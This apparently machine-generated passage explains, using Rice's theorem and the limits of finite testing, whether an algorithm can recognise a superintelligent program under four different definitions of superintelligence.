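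Whether an algorithm can recognise a superintelligent program depends on which of the four meanings of superintelligence we use. If it means solving a problem that no Turing machine can solve, no ordinary program qualifies, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. If it means solving a named set of problems on all their infinitely many instances, with no time limit, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it qualifies. If it means solving more questions on a finite list, answering them faster or getting a higher weighted score on them, we can run the program until a deadline and mark its answers, provided that we know the right ones. But the marks cover only those questions, and no algorithm can tell, for every program that passes, whether it would also be right on all the others.
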